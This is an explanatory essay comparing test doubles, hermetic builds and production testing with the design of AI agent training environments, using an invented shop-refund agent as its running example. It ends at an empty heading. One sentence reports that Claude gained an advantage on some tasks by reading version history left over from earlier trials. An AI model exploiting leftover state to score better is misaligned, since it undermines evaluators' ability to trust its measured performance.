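# Mocks, hermetic builds and integration tests as a precedent for agent sandboxes

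## What mocks, integration tests, hermetic builds and agent environments are

Programmers check most software with automated tests, which are small pieces of code that run part of a program on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. This is easy for a function that adds two numbers, but harder for a program that depends on an outside system, such as a payment system or a mail server, because a test may move real money, send a real message, or fail when somebody else's machine is down. Software engineers have argued for decades over whether tests should touch such systems.

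People who build environments for AI agents now face the same question. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do a job in steps. It runs a command or queries a database, reads the result and chooses the next step. AI companies train and evaluate agents on tasks in purpose-built environments, and the builders have to decide whether the payment system in such an environment is the real one.

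In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints. A customer buys a $40 kettle, a fault at the checkout charges her card twice, and she writes to the shop. The agent must find her order in the shop's database, confirm with the payment service that two charges went through, refund one of them and email the customer. To reach the payment service, it uses one installed software package, which the payment company publishes and updates from time to time. The shop owns the database but not the payment service. It cannot recall an email once it is sent, and it downloads the package from a public site whose contents change.

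### Unit tests and integration tests

Bender's *Testing Overview*, a chapter of a book by Google engineers on how the company develops software, sorts tests by scope, the amount of code a test checks. A unit test checks one small piece, such as the function in the refund example that decides whether two charges are duplicates. An integration test runs several real components together, such as a server and its database, to check whether they work with one another. An end-to-end test covers the whole system. As a very rough guideline, Google aims for 80% of test cases to be unit tests, 15% integration tests and 5% end-to-end tests.

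Bender separates a test's scope from its size, which depends on the resources it uses. A small test runs in a single process and may not use the network or the disk. A medium test may start several processes, including a database, but must stay on one machine. A large test may span many machines. Scope and size often go together, but a test can exercise a lot of code and still be small if lightweight stand-ins replace the database and everything else outside the process.

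Google cares about test size because small tests are fast and deterministic, meaning they always pass or always fail on a given version of the code. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Bender gives the example of a suite of a couple of hundred tests, where tracking down the causes of even a few flaky ones takes up a lot of the team's time. Developers who stop trusting a suite find ways to work around it.

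### Test doubles

A test double is anything that replaces a real dependency during a test. The name comes from the stunt double in films. *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (Fowler, 2007) takes the term from the software author Gerard Meszaros, who distinguished five kinds of test double.

| Kind | What it does | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Fills a required slot; the program never uses it | A blank customer record that a function requires but never reads |
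| Stub | Returns answers that the programmer wrote in advance, and keeps no state | A payment service that reports two $40 charges whenever anyone asks |
| Spy | Works as a stub and also records how the program called it | An email service that delivers nothing and counts the messages |
| Fake | Works, in simplified form | An order database that lives in memory and disappears after the test |
| Mock | Holds a list of the calls it should receive and fails the test if they do not arrive | A payment service that fails the test unless it receives one refund request for $40 |

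Many programmers use "mock" for all five in everyday speech, so Trenk and Bly avoid the word in *Test Doubles*, another chapter of the Google book.

A stub and a fake behave differently when a program changes something and then reads it back. If the agent refunds one charge and then requests the customer's account, the stub still returns two charges and no refund, while a fake payment service with a small in-memory ledger would show the refund. A mock differs from both in how the test decides whether the program passed. Fowler calls the usual method state verification, in which the test examines the state after the program has run, for example whether the ledger now contains one refund. Mocks use behaviour verification, which examines the calls the program made. A program that sends the expected refund request passes such a test even if the real service would have rejected the request.

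Engineers judge a double by its fidelity, which is how closely it matches the behaviour of the real system. Fidelity tends to fall over time because the real system changes and the double doesn't, and this growing difference is called drift. For example, if the payment company begins to require a reason code with every refund, a stub from last year will still accept refunds without one. Two common defences are contract tests and record/replay. A contract test runs the same checks against the real service and its double to show that they agree. Record/replay saves real requests and responses once and returns the saved responses in later tests.

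### Builds, and what "hermetic" means

A build turns the source code that programmers write into a program that a machine can run, usually pulling in many packages written by other people. Kuefler's *Build Systems and Build Philosophy* calls a build system correct if any developer, on any machine, gets the same result from the same source files and other inputs. Ordinary build scripts break this rule in ways that are easy to miss. A script may download a file that has since changed, write the current time into its output, or assume that a tool is in a folder where only the script's author has it. In the refund example, a script that fetches the newest version of the payment package can produce different programs on Monday and Friday, even though nobody at the shop has changed the code.

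A hermetic build avoids this by depending only on declared, fixed inputs. The documentation of Bazel, a build tool that Google released as open source in 2015, describes two components of hermeticity. Isolation means that libraries and tools on the host machine don't affect the result. Source identity means the tool checks that the inputs are the same by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Engineers say they "pin" a package when they fix it to one exact version.

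Some definitions of a hermetic build are stricter. An early draft of SLSA, a security standard for the path from source code to released software, required hermetic builds only at the highest of its four levels. Under SLSA's *Requirements*, a hermetic build had to declare every step, source and dependency in advance, using references that can never change, and run its steps with no network access. The draft listed "reproducible" as a separate requirement, meaning that repeating the build gives output identical to the last bit. A build can be hermetic without being reproducible, for instance if it stamps the time of day into the finished program.

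Bender defines a hermetic test as one that contains everything needed to set up, run and clear away its own environment, so it should not rely on a database that other tests share. In 2012 the Google Testing Blog also applied the term to servers. A hermetic server is a "server in a box", which engineers can start on one machine with no network connection. It is real software rather than a test double, but the test controls when it starts and stops.

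### Agent environments

An agent environment is the set of files, programs, tools, data and scoring rules that an agent works with. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI in 2026, divide it into two parts. The first, the environment itself, is the set of actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine what each action does, such as a file system or a simulated application. The second, a task, is a written instruction plus a grader, the code or model that scores the attempt. For example, in a copy of the Airbnb website, a task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates. Suppliers often deliver an environment as a Docker container, a package that holds a program with the files and settings it needs and runs apart from the rest of the machine.

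For the refund agent, the tools are a database query, a connection to the payment service, an email function and a place to run code. The state is everything those tools can read or change: the order rows, the ledger of charges, the sent messages and the installed package. The task is the customer's complaint and a rule for scoring the result. If engineers replace the payment service with substitute code, or with a language model that makes up plausible replies, the agent has a simulated tool, which is a test double.

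Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Its sketch of a customer-refund evaluation scores both. Checking that the refund went through and the ticket is closed is state verification. The evaluation also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation, which is behaviour verification, much as a mock would do it.

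A deterministic test needs only one run, but an agent's task needs many because a language model does not act the same way every time. Anthropic's engineers call each attempt a trial and use two measures of reliability. If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*. An agent that succeeds three times in four has about a 98% chance of at least one success in three trials, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. The second measure matters for an agent that handles a shop's refunds, because it needs to succeed every time.

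Training needs repetition for another reason. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt and adjusts the model to favour what worked. If every attempt gets the same score, comparing them gives no basis for adjusting the model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

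All those attempts have to start from the same state. If the first trial refunds the duplicate charge and the second uses the same ledger, the second has no duplicate to refund and its score is meaningless. Leftover data can also help an agent unfairly. Anthropic's engineers saw Claude, the company's model, gain an advantage on some tasks by reading the version history from earlier trials. A private database is easy to reset 128 times, but a payment company will not rewind its live ledger for a test.

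### Fidelity against hermeticity

In *Larger Testing*, also from the Google book, Graves judges the set-up for a test by two measures. Fidelity is how accurately the set-up reflects the system real users meet, including its configuration and the arrangement of its machines. Hermeticity is how isolated it is from anything other than the test in question, including other people's use of the same machines. Graves writes that the two are often "in direct conflict".

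Google's test set-ups show why. Engineers can pack the whole system into one process, where little can disturb it, but production does not run that way. They can spread it over several machines, as production does, and accept more trouble from the network. Or they can test in a shared environment, such as a staging system (a rehearsal copy for the whole company) or production itself. That takes the least work to set up and comes closest to reality, but tests collide with other users, and a mistake in production reaches customers. Real programs that run together on one machine with their production configuration do fairly well on both measures, though. Size and ownership limit this option, because Google cannot practically run many copies of all its interconnected services, and the shop in the refund example has no copy of the payment company's software.

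### What comes in and what goes out

An environment is hermetic if nothing undeclared can influence the result. Containment means preventing a program's actions from having effects outside its environment. A sandbox restricts what a program or agent can read, write or reach. Engineers can use one for either purpose, which is partly why people confuse the two ideas.

A fully pinned container can still affect the outside world. Suppose the shop's engineers put the refund agent in a Docker container and fix everything inside it by hash: the operating system files, the programming language, the payment package and a frozen copy of the order database. Every trial then starts from identical bytes on any machine. But according to Docker's *Networking overview*, containers have networking switched on by default and can make outgoing connections. If the engineers also left the shop's working mail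 password in the configuration, the agent can send real email, and a customer may receive 128 apologies if the task runs 128 times.

This container would not count as hermetic under SLSA's definition, which rules out network access during a build step, and strictly speaking the mail server's reply is an undeclared input. But if the program ignores the reply, every run produces the same result inside the container and does the same harm to the customer's inbox. Cutting off the network prevents both the undeclared input and the harm, so engineers who test ordinary programs seldom need to ask which of the two problems they are solving.

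A machine can also be well contained without being hermetic. For example, it may have no network connection, but its agent may still find files left over from earlier trials and whatever package version somebody installed last spring.

People who evaluate AI models for dangerous abilities worry mostly about containment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published a protocol for choosing how tightly to confine an agent, with separate isolation grades for the tools the model may use, the host machine it might break out of, and the outside systems it can reach over the network. An environment could get the strictest grade on all three and still give different results on different days.

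### Three positions

Engineers tend to take one of three positions on the payment service in the refund example. Some would use test doubles and accept that the agent never uses the real service. Others would use the real service, because no substitute behaves exactly like it, and accept the cost and the risk. A third group would run real software hermetically, in private copies that start fresh for each trial. Few teams take the same position on every dependency. The shop could easily run its own order database hermetically, with the payment package pinned beside it, but it would still have to choose between a test double and the live service for payments.

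## The case for replacing outside services with test doubles

Mock objects grew out of a complaint about getters. An object-oriented program consists of objects, each of which holds some data and the functions that work on it, and programmers try to hide that data from the rest of the program. A getter is a function that reveals a piece of it. According to Methods and Tools' *Responsibility Driven Design with Mock Objects*, a group of developers in the United Kingdom had to keep adding getters in 1999 so that their tests could check the results, and their manager told them, "I want no getters in the code!"

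Tim Mackinnon, Steve Freeman and Philip Craig described a solution in a 2000 paper on what they called endo-testing. As *The end of endotesting* explains, the test gives the code a mock object that fails as soon as it receives an unexpected call. The test checks the calls the code makes to other objects, so nobody has to add a getter to expose its internal state.

### Mocks as a design tool

Freeman and his colleague Nat Pryce came to value mocks mainly for their effect on a program's design. In 2004 they wrote *Mock Roles, Not Objects* with Mackinnon and Joe Walnes; its abstract is on the *Articles and Papers* page for jMock, a mocking tool they built. They present mocks as an extension of test-driven development, in which programmers write each test before the code it checks. They argue that mocks guide programmers towards a coherent set of types, the kinds of object that make up a program.

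In Fowler's description, the programmer starts at the outside of the system and writes a test for the first object, using mocks for everything that object needs. The calls expected of each mock become the specification for the next object in, and the programmer repeats the process until nothing is left to mock. In the refund example, the first test might cover the code that handles a complaint. While writing it, the programmer finds that this code needs a way to list a customer's charges and a way to refund one of them. Those two functions become the boundary between the shop's code and whatever handles payments, even if the payment company's package offers two hundred others.

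Freeman defended this view at a 2009 conference session, reported in *Mocks are not about isolation but about responsibilities* (2009). He disagreed with people who see mocks mainly as a way to isolate a unit test, arguing that an object's responsibilities lie in the messages it sends, so a test should "fire an event and see that the appropriate messages have been sent".

The inventors of mock objects therefore offer only limited support to anyone who wants to mock a payment company. They had tried using mocks in place of databases, user interfaces and external libraries. Walnes wrote in *OT2004 : Mock Objects* (2004) that this "turned out to be a bad approach", and that they began to succeed when they mocked only types they could change. On this advice, the shop would write its own small payment interface with the two functions above and mock that instead of the company's package. Trenk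 and Bly give similar advice to teams that depend on an API (the set of calls a service accepts) whose owners won't supply a fake. They suggest wrapping every call to the API in a single class and writing a fake version of that class. The wrapper still needs its own test, which a mock can't provide.

Fowler calls followers of Freeman and Pryce "mockists" and contrasts them with classical testers. Others call the two styles London and Detroit, after the places where they developed. Fowler's example is an order that fills itself from a warehouse and sends an email if there isn't enough stock. A mockist replaces both the warehouse and the email service with mocks. A classical tester uses the real warehouse object, because it is easy to create, and replaces only the email service.

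Mockists have practical arguments as well as design ones. If someone breaks the warehouse code, a mockist suite usually fails only in the warehouse's own tests, while a classical suite may also fail wherever an order uses a warehouse. Mockists also have less to set up, since each test needs only one real object and mocks of its immediate neighbours. Classical testers reply that they reuse their set-up code and can usually find the broken object quickly, because it's the one they have just edited. Fowler, who remains a classical tester, worries that mockist tests depend on how the code does its job and so break when a programmer rearranges it, though he admits he has tried the style only on toy programs.

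Both schools, however, use a double for the email service, because the real one would send messages to customers. Classical testers don't much mind which kind of double they use. The two schools disagree about the parts of a program that its developers wrote and can run for free.

### Speed, repeatability, rare errors, fees and other people

The more common reasons for using doubles have little to do with design, and the first is speed. Trenk and Bly note that one extra second per test may be reasonable for five tests but not for 500, where it adds more than eight minutes to every run. *Mock objects for testing Java systems*, a study of why developers mock, lists databases and web services as dependencies that can slow a test down and take a lot of time to set up.

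Doubles also make tests repeatable. A test that reads a web page can fail because the server is overloaded or somebody has edited the page, neither of which is a fault in the code. Trenk and Bly recommend a double here, and another for the computer's clock, so that a test's result doesn't depend on when it runs. Repeatability matters even more when the program under test is an AI agent, whose own results vary. If the refund agent's success rate drops from 75% to 60% against an unchanging double of the payment service, the engineers can at least rule out a change in the service as the cause.

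A double can produce failures on demand. Thomas and Hunt (2002), in *Mock objects*, mention devices that don't exist yet and network errors that programmers can't generate on their own machines. A payment service may be unavailable for only a few minutes a year, and a shop that uses it can't ask the provider to switch it off for a test. With a stub, a programmer can make every refund request fail by writing one line.

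Calling a real service can also cost money. Trenk and Bly use an online shop's credit card service as their main example and say it would be infeasible to call the real one in a test because of the transaction fees. Their simplest double returns "true" for every charge. This is enough to check that the shop refuses an expired card, because the shop's code should reject the card before it contacts the service.

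The last reason is that a test using a real service can affect other people. Fowler's email double exists because a test shouldn't email customers. Issuing a refund or placing an order that sends a delivery to somebody's house raises the same problem.

Google's engineers apply these reasons to other companies' services as a general rule. Graves advises against automated tests that use a real third-party API, because the other company may offer no shared environment for testing and may charge for the traffic. He considers the boundary with such a service a natural place to split a large test in two. Trenk and Bly would replace the credit card company's server with a fake, or failing that with a hermetic server. This advice carries some weight because Google's engineers otherwise prefer real implementations where they can use them, and many have turned away from mocking frameworks, the tools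 that generate doubles automatically.

### The combinations argument

All of these are reasons to use a double when a better option is impractical. J. B. Rainsberger, a programmer and trainer, goes further in *Beware the Integrated Tests Scam*, a post on his blog The Code Whisperer, arguing that tests of many real components together can't do the job even when they're practical. He defines an integrated test as any test whose result depends on more than one piece of non-trivial behaviour being correct, which includes most integration tests and all end-to-end tests.

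Suppose the refund program has three components: one finds the order, one calls the payment service and one writes the email. Each has 10 paths, or ways its code can run depending on the input. A test that runs all three together follows one path through each, so covering every combination takes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 tests. Testing each component separately, with doubles for the other two, takes 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Adding a fourth component with 10 paths raises these totals to 10,000 and 40. In general, covering *k* components with *n* paths each takes *n*^*k* tests if they run together and *k* × *n* if they are tested separately.

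Rainsberger's example is a web application with about 10 layers. Three branches at each layer give 3^10 paths, or about 59,000, and four give more than a million. He assumes 100,000 tests to keep the arithmetic simple. At 50 tests a second, the suite takes a little over half an hour, which he thinks is long enough that programmers will stop running it as they work. Writing the tests at 10 minutes each would take 2,778 six-hour working days. A team that writes 50 tests a week will have 2,500 after a year, or 2.5% of the total. When a customer finds a bug, the team adds a few more integrated tests and feels safer, but the program grows faster than the tests do.

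The figures overstate the problem, because many combinations can't occur and many others, as Rainsberger concedes, repeat one another. If the refund program finds no order, for example, it never reaches the payment service, so the later paths don't apply. One commenter, Aslak Hellesøy, proposed choosing a small set of high-value tests by the pairwise method, which covers every pair of paths in different components but not every full combination. For the three components above, 100 well-chosen tests would be enough. Rainsberger replies that this still isn't thorough testing, and that programmers could test each component thoroughly on its own with similar effort.

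The 30 separate tests can stand in for the 1,000 only if each double behaves like the real component, and none of the 30 tests checks that. Programmers need some other check, such as contract tests, at every boundary. They just need the discipline to add these checks at boundaries inside the shop's own program, but for the boundary with the payment company, someone also has to find out how the company's service behaves.

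Rainsberger has softened his tone since he first published the post. He changed the title, which used to call integrated tests a scam outright, and in 2023 he added a note saying "I don't hate integrated tests, but neither do I trust them". In The Code Whisperer's *Clearing Up the Integrated Tests Scam*, he says he still writes a few to check quickly that the system starts and runs, or to demonstrate it to customers. He doesn't rely on them to show that each part behaves correctly. Graves thinks large tests are necessary, but he makes much the same argument about the number of cases to test. He says that testing every end-to-end possibility is already difficult for a small social network with six servers and three databases, and gets much harder with each added service.

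### The same case for agents' tools

Researchers who train AI agents give the same reasons, mostly without citing the software engineers. Speed and rate limits matter most because reinforcement learning needs so many attempts. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *GTM* that a commercial web search service typically takes two to three seconds per query and may allow only 100 queries a minute, while training can require millions of calls. At that limit, a million searches would take about a week. They add that many tools charge for each call and that engineers have to keep repairing the connections as the services change.

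Their replacement is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. It reads a tool's description and the agent's request, then writes what the tool might have returned. They trained it on examples covering more than 20,000 tools, including faulty requests paired with suitable error messages. A larger language model wrote these examples, so the simulator learned from another model's predictions of how the tools respond.

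*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang et al., 2026) calls live APIs "impractical due to cost, instability, and privacy risks". Its simulator has three parts, each with a counterpart in ordinary testing. A set of rules rejects malformed requests and injects errors such as rate limits and network failures, much as testers have long produced rare errors on demand. A language model, trained on 241,949 real requests and responses, answers the valid requests. A store of real and simulated responses lets the system reuse earlier answers, much as in record/replay. The simulator covers 50,011 tool interfaces, far more than a team could fake by hand, but the paper lists its reliance on simulation among its limitations.

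*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives fees and rate limits as reasons to simulate tools, along with the risk that an agent will post private content on social media, delete files, send emails or place orders while it is still working out what to do. Such mistakes "may be difficult to safely undo". The simulator checks each call with rules and a language model, generates a reply in the right format, and keeps a written summary of the state, so that a basket of three apples holds two after the agent removes one. Every retry starts from the same saved state.

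Zhang and colleagues have the agent rehearse in the simulator when it is given a task. The agent tries out plans until one appears to work, then uses that plan as a guide while carrying out the task with the real tools. This raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a tool-use benchmark from 76.93% to 84.62%. But the benchmark's "real" tools for longer tasks are themselves hand-written simulations, so the result doesn't show how much rehearsal helps with a live service.

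Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) take the case furthest in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language*. Citing the cost and limited availability of real users and tools, they use one freely available model with 8 billion parameters to write the tasks, simulate the user and the tools, and score the result. The model needs only the tools' names and parameters, so the tools never have to run.

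Tang and colleagues also argue that such a simulator doesn't need to match the real world. If an agent asks for the weather in Seattle and is told light rain and 52 °F, it matters little whether that is true, because the agent is learning to pick the right tool, pass the right city and date, and read the reply correctly. For that, "reasonable and consistent interaction feedback is enough". Trenk and Bly make nearly the same point about fakes, which they say need perfect fidelity only from the perspective of the test. Their example is a fake hashing function, which can return a different fingerprint from the real one as long as each input gets its own.

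The case for test doubles is more convincing for a weather service than for a payment service. An agent can learn to read a forecast from invented weather, but if a simulated payment service accepts refunds that the real one would refuse, the agent learns a procedure that fails in real use. Measurements are needed to show how often language models make such mistakes when they simulate tools.

### The refund task with a stubbed payment service

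For the shop, the simplest double is a stub. The agent sees the same two tools, one that lists a customer's charges and one that refunds a charge, with the same names and the same request and reply formats. The code behind them returns answers that the engineers wrote instead of contacting the payment company, and the engineers can write a different set of answers for each situation they want to test.

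| Situation | Reply when the agent lists charges | Reply when the agent asks for a refund | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary complaint | Two charges of $40 | Accepted | Refund one charge and email the customer |
| Mistaken complaint | One charge of $40 | Accepted | Refund nothing and explain why |
| Service failure | Two charges of $40 | Service unavailable | Avoid telling the customer that her money is on its way |
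| Lost reply | Two charges of $40 | No reply | Find out whether the refund went through before asking again |

The engineers can run each row 128 times without moving any money or resetting the stub. In the second row, the stub accepts a refund that the agent shouldn't request, so the engineers can see the agent make the mistake.

There is no ledger to inspect afterwards, so the engineers have to record the agent's calls, as a spy does, and check them. Trenk and Bly advise programmers to check only the calls that change something, such as sending an email or saving a record, because tests that also check lookups break whenever the program gathers information differently. This advice suits agents, which may list the charges once on one attempt and four times on the next. The grader for the first row should require exactly one refund request, for $40 on one of the two charges, and one email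 to the right customer. It should ignore the rest.

A stub isn't enough for the fourth row. A careful agent that gets no reply will list the charges again, but with a stub it can't tell a lost reply from a failed refund, so the grader can't fairly penalize it for requesting the refund twice. The engineers need a fake, which can record the refund and withhold only the reply.

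## The case for testing against the real service

If the shop's engineers don't know that the payment company refuses certain refunds, their stub will accept those refunds and their tests will pass. People who prefer real components in tests want to avoid this kind of mistake. Some use only software they can run themselves, while others test on the live system that customers use.

### Classical testing and the 2014 debate

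Because classical testers use real objects where they can, their unit tests are also small integration tests. In Fowler's order example, the classical test also runs the real warehouse code, so it can catch mistakes in how the order and warehouse work together that a mockist test can't.

*Mockists Are Dead. Long Live Classicists*, a post on the site of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a mistake its author has seen several times. A programmer writes an object that displays another object's errors. The code calls a function named "error", but the real function is named "errors". In Ruby, a test can stub a function that doesn't exist, so the programmer stubs "error" and the test passes, although the code is wrong. A test that used the real object would have failed.

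The best-known argument about testing against real services began with *TDD is dead. Long live testing* (2014), in which David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, criticized test-driven development (TDD). He thought that programmers who write unit tests first distort their designs to avoid anything slow, such as a database. He ran his own tests against the real database, and he wanted fewer unit tests and more system tests, which operate the whole program through a web browser.

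A week later, in *Slow database test fallacy* (2014), he answered the objection about speed with figures from Basecamp, his company's main product. Its tests of stored data made 3,333 checks, all on the real database, in 80 seconds. The full suite took four and a half minutes, and the tests for a single type of object took under four seconds. Because he controls the database, he could run each test inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can undo together. Cancelling the transaction at the end of each test restored the database, so every test used the real database and still started fresh.

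Heinemeier Hansson then held five public conversations with Fowler and Kent Beck, the programmer who developed TDD. According to Fowler's minutes, *Is TDD Dead?* (2014), Heinemeier Hansson blamed TDD for "test-induced design damage", such as code that grows from 10 lines to 60 so that programmers can test each layer alone. Beck replied that he thought the fault lay in particular design decisions, and compared blaming TDD to driving a car to a bad place and blaming the car.

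They disagreed much less about mocks. Beck rarely uses them, and he worries that people who use them struggle to refactor their code. Heinemeier Hansson said programmers can't simply swap a web service for an in-memory store, because the two behave differently in operation. Beck agreed, saying the two fail in different ways and "you may think you're decoupled, but you're really, really not". An in-memory ledger, for example, won't lose its network connection halfway through a refund.

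Classical testers generally don't extend this argument to other companies' services. The Thoughtworks post accepts doubles for web service calls and objects mainly to programmers isolating parts of their own code from each other. *Mocking isn't evil, but avoid it anyway*, by a Cash App engineer, recommends running mostly real code and using fakes where a program contacts another service or writes to a database.

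Heinemeier Hansson later lost faith in system tests. In *System tests have failed*, he says he has wasted far more time making them reliable than they have saved him by catching bugs. HEY, his company's email service, had some 300 of them, and he planned to remove most. He would keep a few as smoke tests, which check only that the system loads and does the basics, because they catch configuration faults. He is criticizing tests that operate a browser, though, and doesn't retract his case for testing on a real database.

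### Google's change of practice

Google came to prefer real implementations after years of using mocks. Trenk and Bly write that mocking frameworks at first seemed to suit every problem, because an engineer could test one piece of code without building anything it depended on. Engineers took several years to recognize that the tests needed constant upkeep, rarely found bugs, and filled up with repetitive code that fell out of step with the real implementation. Trenk and Bly give no figures, so this account rests on the judgement of experienced engineers.

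In one example, such a test is supposed to check that a program charges a credit card. The engineer replaces the card server and a transaction processor with doubles and scripts five replies. One reply reports that the payment failed, yet the test checks only that the program requested the payment. In the improved version, the program uses a card server that keeps its own records, and the test queries that server for the most recent charge on the card. The server is still either a fake or a real one running hermetically.

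Their guidance is to use the real implementation first, a fake if that isn't feasible, and stubs or checks on calls only after that. They prefer the real implementation if it meets three criteria:

- **It is fast.** They set no fixed limit. In borderline cases they suggest using the real thing until it becomes too slow.
- **It is deterministic.** A component that rarely makes a test flaky may not need replacing, but one that often does probably should go.
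- **It has simple dependencies.** Some objects need many others before they can exist. Even then, engineers should try to reuse the code that builds the object in production before they reach for a mock.

An amount of money or a date easily meets all three criteria. The shop's order database probably does too, since the engineers can run it on their own machine with known contents. The payment service does badly on all three, because tests reach it over a network, its data changes for reasons outside the test, and nobody at the shop can build a copy.

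Graves uses a calculation to argue for real components in larger tests. If a test replaces two services with doubles that are each only 10% accurate, he puts the likelihood of a bug when the real services run together at 1 − (0.1 × 0.1), or 99%. With *k* doubles of accuracy *f*, the same formula gives 1 − *f*^*k*, so ten doubles that are each 95% accurate still leave a 40% chance of a bug. The formula is crude because it treats accuracy as the chance that a double hides nothing and assumes that the doubles go wrong independently. But it is a useful counterweight to Rainsberger's argument because it shows how risk builds up when a team tests components separately.

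### Testing in production

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company releases software, says that engineers can't detect every defect before a release receives real traffic, because test environments never match production exactly and tests don't cover every scenario. Google's engineers therefore keep testing after release.

The simplest technique is a prober, a program that performs a known action on the live system and checks the answer. Graves gives the example of running a Google search and checking that a result comes back, without checking what it contains. This shows whether the live system is currently working, whatever the cause of any failure. Probers should only read data, because changing it may break their own later checks or affect users.

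Google's *Testing for Reliability* describes a related check, the configuration test, which compares a production program's actual configuration with the approved file and reports any differences. A hermetic test can't find these differences because it doesn't examine the live system. Configuration tests matter at Google, where Graves says configuration changes are the leading cause of major outages. One global outage in 2013 followed an untested network configuration change.

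A canary release gives a new version to a small share of users for a limited time, while engineers compare its behaviour with the old version's. In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests. If the engineers send it only 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 1%, and they can withdraw it before most users notice.

Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases across the food-order company CloudKitchens in the third quarter of 2025. The most common faults in the early period were requests that became slower or failed more often, and programs that crashed or ran out of memory. Dauginis and Chen also describe faults that the canaries missed. If an engineer accidentally deletes a function that other programs call, the new version has no figures to compare with the old one's. If a new version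 changes the data format, it may even show fewer errors than the old version, because only the new one can read the new format. The company now also tracks business operations from end to end.

Engineers can also run the old and new versions on the same requests and compare the results. Graves thinks this may be the most common form of larger testing at Google. Google usually does it in isolated copies fed with production traffic, but GitHub, a site where programmers store and combine code, has done it in production. *Move Fast and Fix Things* describes how GitHub's engineers replaced the code that merges two versions of a file. For a sample of real requests, the site ran both the old and the new code, gave the user the old result, and logged any difference. The engineers began with 1% of requests and spent four days fixing mismatches. They then ran the comparison on every request for 24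 hours without finding another mismatch.

One mismatch came from a file with exactly 768 conflicts, places where the two versions disagreed. The old code returned the number of conflicts as its exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, and zero meant a clean merge. But the shell, the program that ran the merge script, keeps only the lowest eight bits of an exit code, so any multiple of 256, including 768, becomes zero. GitHub had been treating a broken file as a successful merge. According to the post, this was one of two serious bugs that had gone undetected for years. A programmer would be unlikely to write a test with 768 conflicts, but the case turned up among tens of millions of real merges.

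GitHub (2023) describes using the same method again to move to a newer merge program, which was about ten times faster on average. The method suits merges because the site can compute a merge and discard the result. It also needs human judgement, because a difference alone doesn't show which version is wrong. In the first experiment, some of the faults were in the old code and some in the new. Some mismatches were only differences in timestamps.

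### Agents on live websites and tool servers

Some people who build benchmarks for AI agents make the same case for testing on the real system. *ClawBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday tasks on live websites, focusing on tasks that require submitting information rather than just looking it up. It argues that copied websites and read-only live tests are useful for controlled evaluation but avoid many of the constraints an agent meets when it acts for somebody on a production site.

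*MCP-Atlas* (2026) argues for testing agents against real tools. Its 1,000 tasks use 36 production servers that offer 220 tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to outside software. Live services limit how often an agent may call them, split long answers into pages, return data in a format from a different version, and fail briefly. According to the paper, mocked environments leave out such conditions "by design". The benchmark still uses some hermetic methods, running the servers in containers, fixing their versions and restarting them between runs.

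*Fara-1.5* (2026), on training agents that operate a computer, notes that live websites change from day to day, which makes it difficult to compare results fairly, so its researchers refresh outdated tasks. *LiveMCP-101* (2025) handles changing answers by running a human-checked plan alongside the agent and using the plan's result as the reference. This resembles GitHub's comparison of old and new code on the same request.

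Missing data is another problem. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) covers 121 tool servers and 24 models. The strongest agents solve only about half the tasks, and no model solves roughly a third of them. But according to the paper, some otherwise valid tasks fail because a file or database table they need no longer exists, so some of the unsolved third may be impossible rather than hard.

Live scores also mix two causes of failure. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how ready online shops are for AI agents, notes that an agent may fail a live task because it made a mistake or because the site didn't allow what it tried to do. Agents complete far fewer tasks on live sites than earlier results suggested, and the gap is hard to interpret when the two causes are mixed. A developer who wants to know whether the agent will work cares about both causes, but one who is training it needs to separate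 them.

The builders also hold back at the last step. In *ClawBench*, software intercepts the final irreversible request, so no real order goes through. *Fara-1.5* counts a run as a success if the agent properly stops at a critical point, such as a page that asks for personal details the agent doesn't have. These precautions are sensible, but the agent never sees how the real site responds to the most important request.

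### What the real payment service would reveal

In the refund task, that response is where the stub is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the customer phoned the shop an hour before she wrote, and an employee started refunding the second charge on the payment company's website. The company is still processing the refund, so its list shows both $40 charges as paid. When the agent asks to refund the second charge, the service refuses because a refund is already pending, but the stub would have accepted the request.

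A good agent would tell the customer that her refund is on its way. A worse one might repeat the request until it gives up. The most expensive mistake would be to refund the other $40 charge, which the service would accept because no refund is pending on it. The customer would then have paid nothing for her kettle.

The production techniques differ in how much of this they would show. A prober that lists a test customer's charges would detect a change in the list's format, but it would never receive the refusal because it never requests a refund. If the shop gave a new version of the agent 5% of its complaints as a canary, the refusal would appear in the logs the first time a customer had phoned before writing. The second refund would be harder to spot because the service reports it as a success, so the engineers would have to compare the refunds with the complaints to find it.

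Running old and new agents on the same complaint is harder than comparing merges, because the shop can't discard a refund once it has issued one. It would have to block the new agent's request, as *ClawBench* does, so the new agent wouldn't receive the refusal either.

The engineers could instead create the situation on purpose. They could buy a kettle with a company card, charge the card twice, start one refund by hand and have the agent handle the complaint. One attempt would show them the exact wording of the refusal and whether the list of charges mentions a pending refund. Running the task 128 times this way would require 128 double-charged orders, plus any fees, so after the first attempt it would be better to add the refusal to their test double.

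## The case for hermetic builds and hermetic servers

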